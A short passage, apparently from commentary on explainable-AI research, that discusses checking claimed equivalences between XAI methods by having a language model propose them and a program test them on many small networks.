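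The study also excluded equivalences, which are among the most useful links between XAI methods and are easier to check than most. A language model could propose that two methods are equivalent under certain conditions, and a program could run both on thousands of small networks that meet those conditions. A single mismatch in their scores would refute the claim, though matching scores wouldn't prove it.
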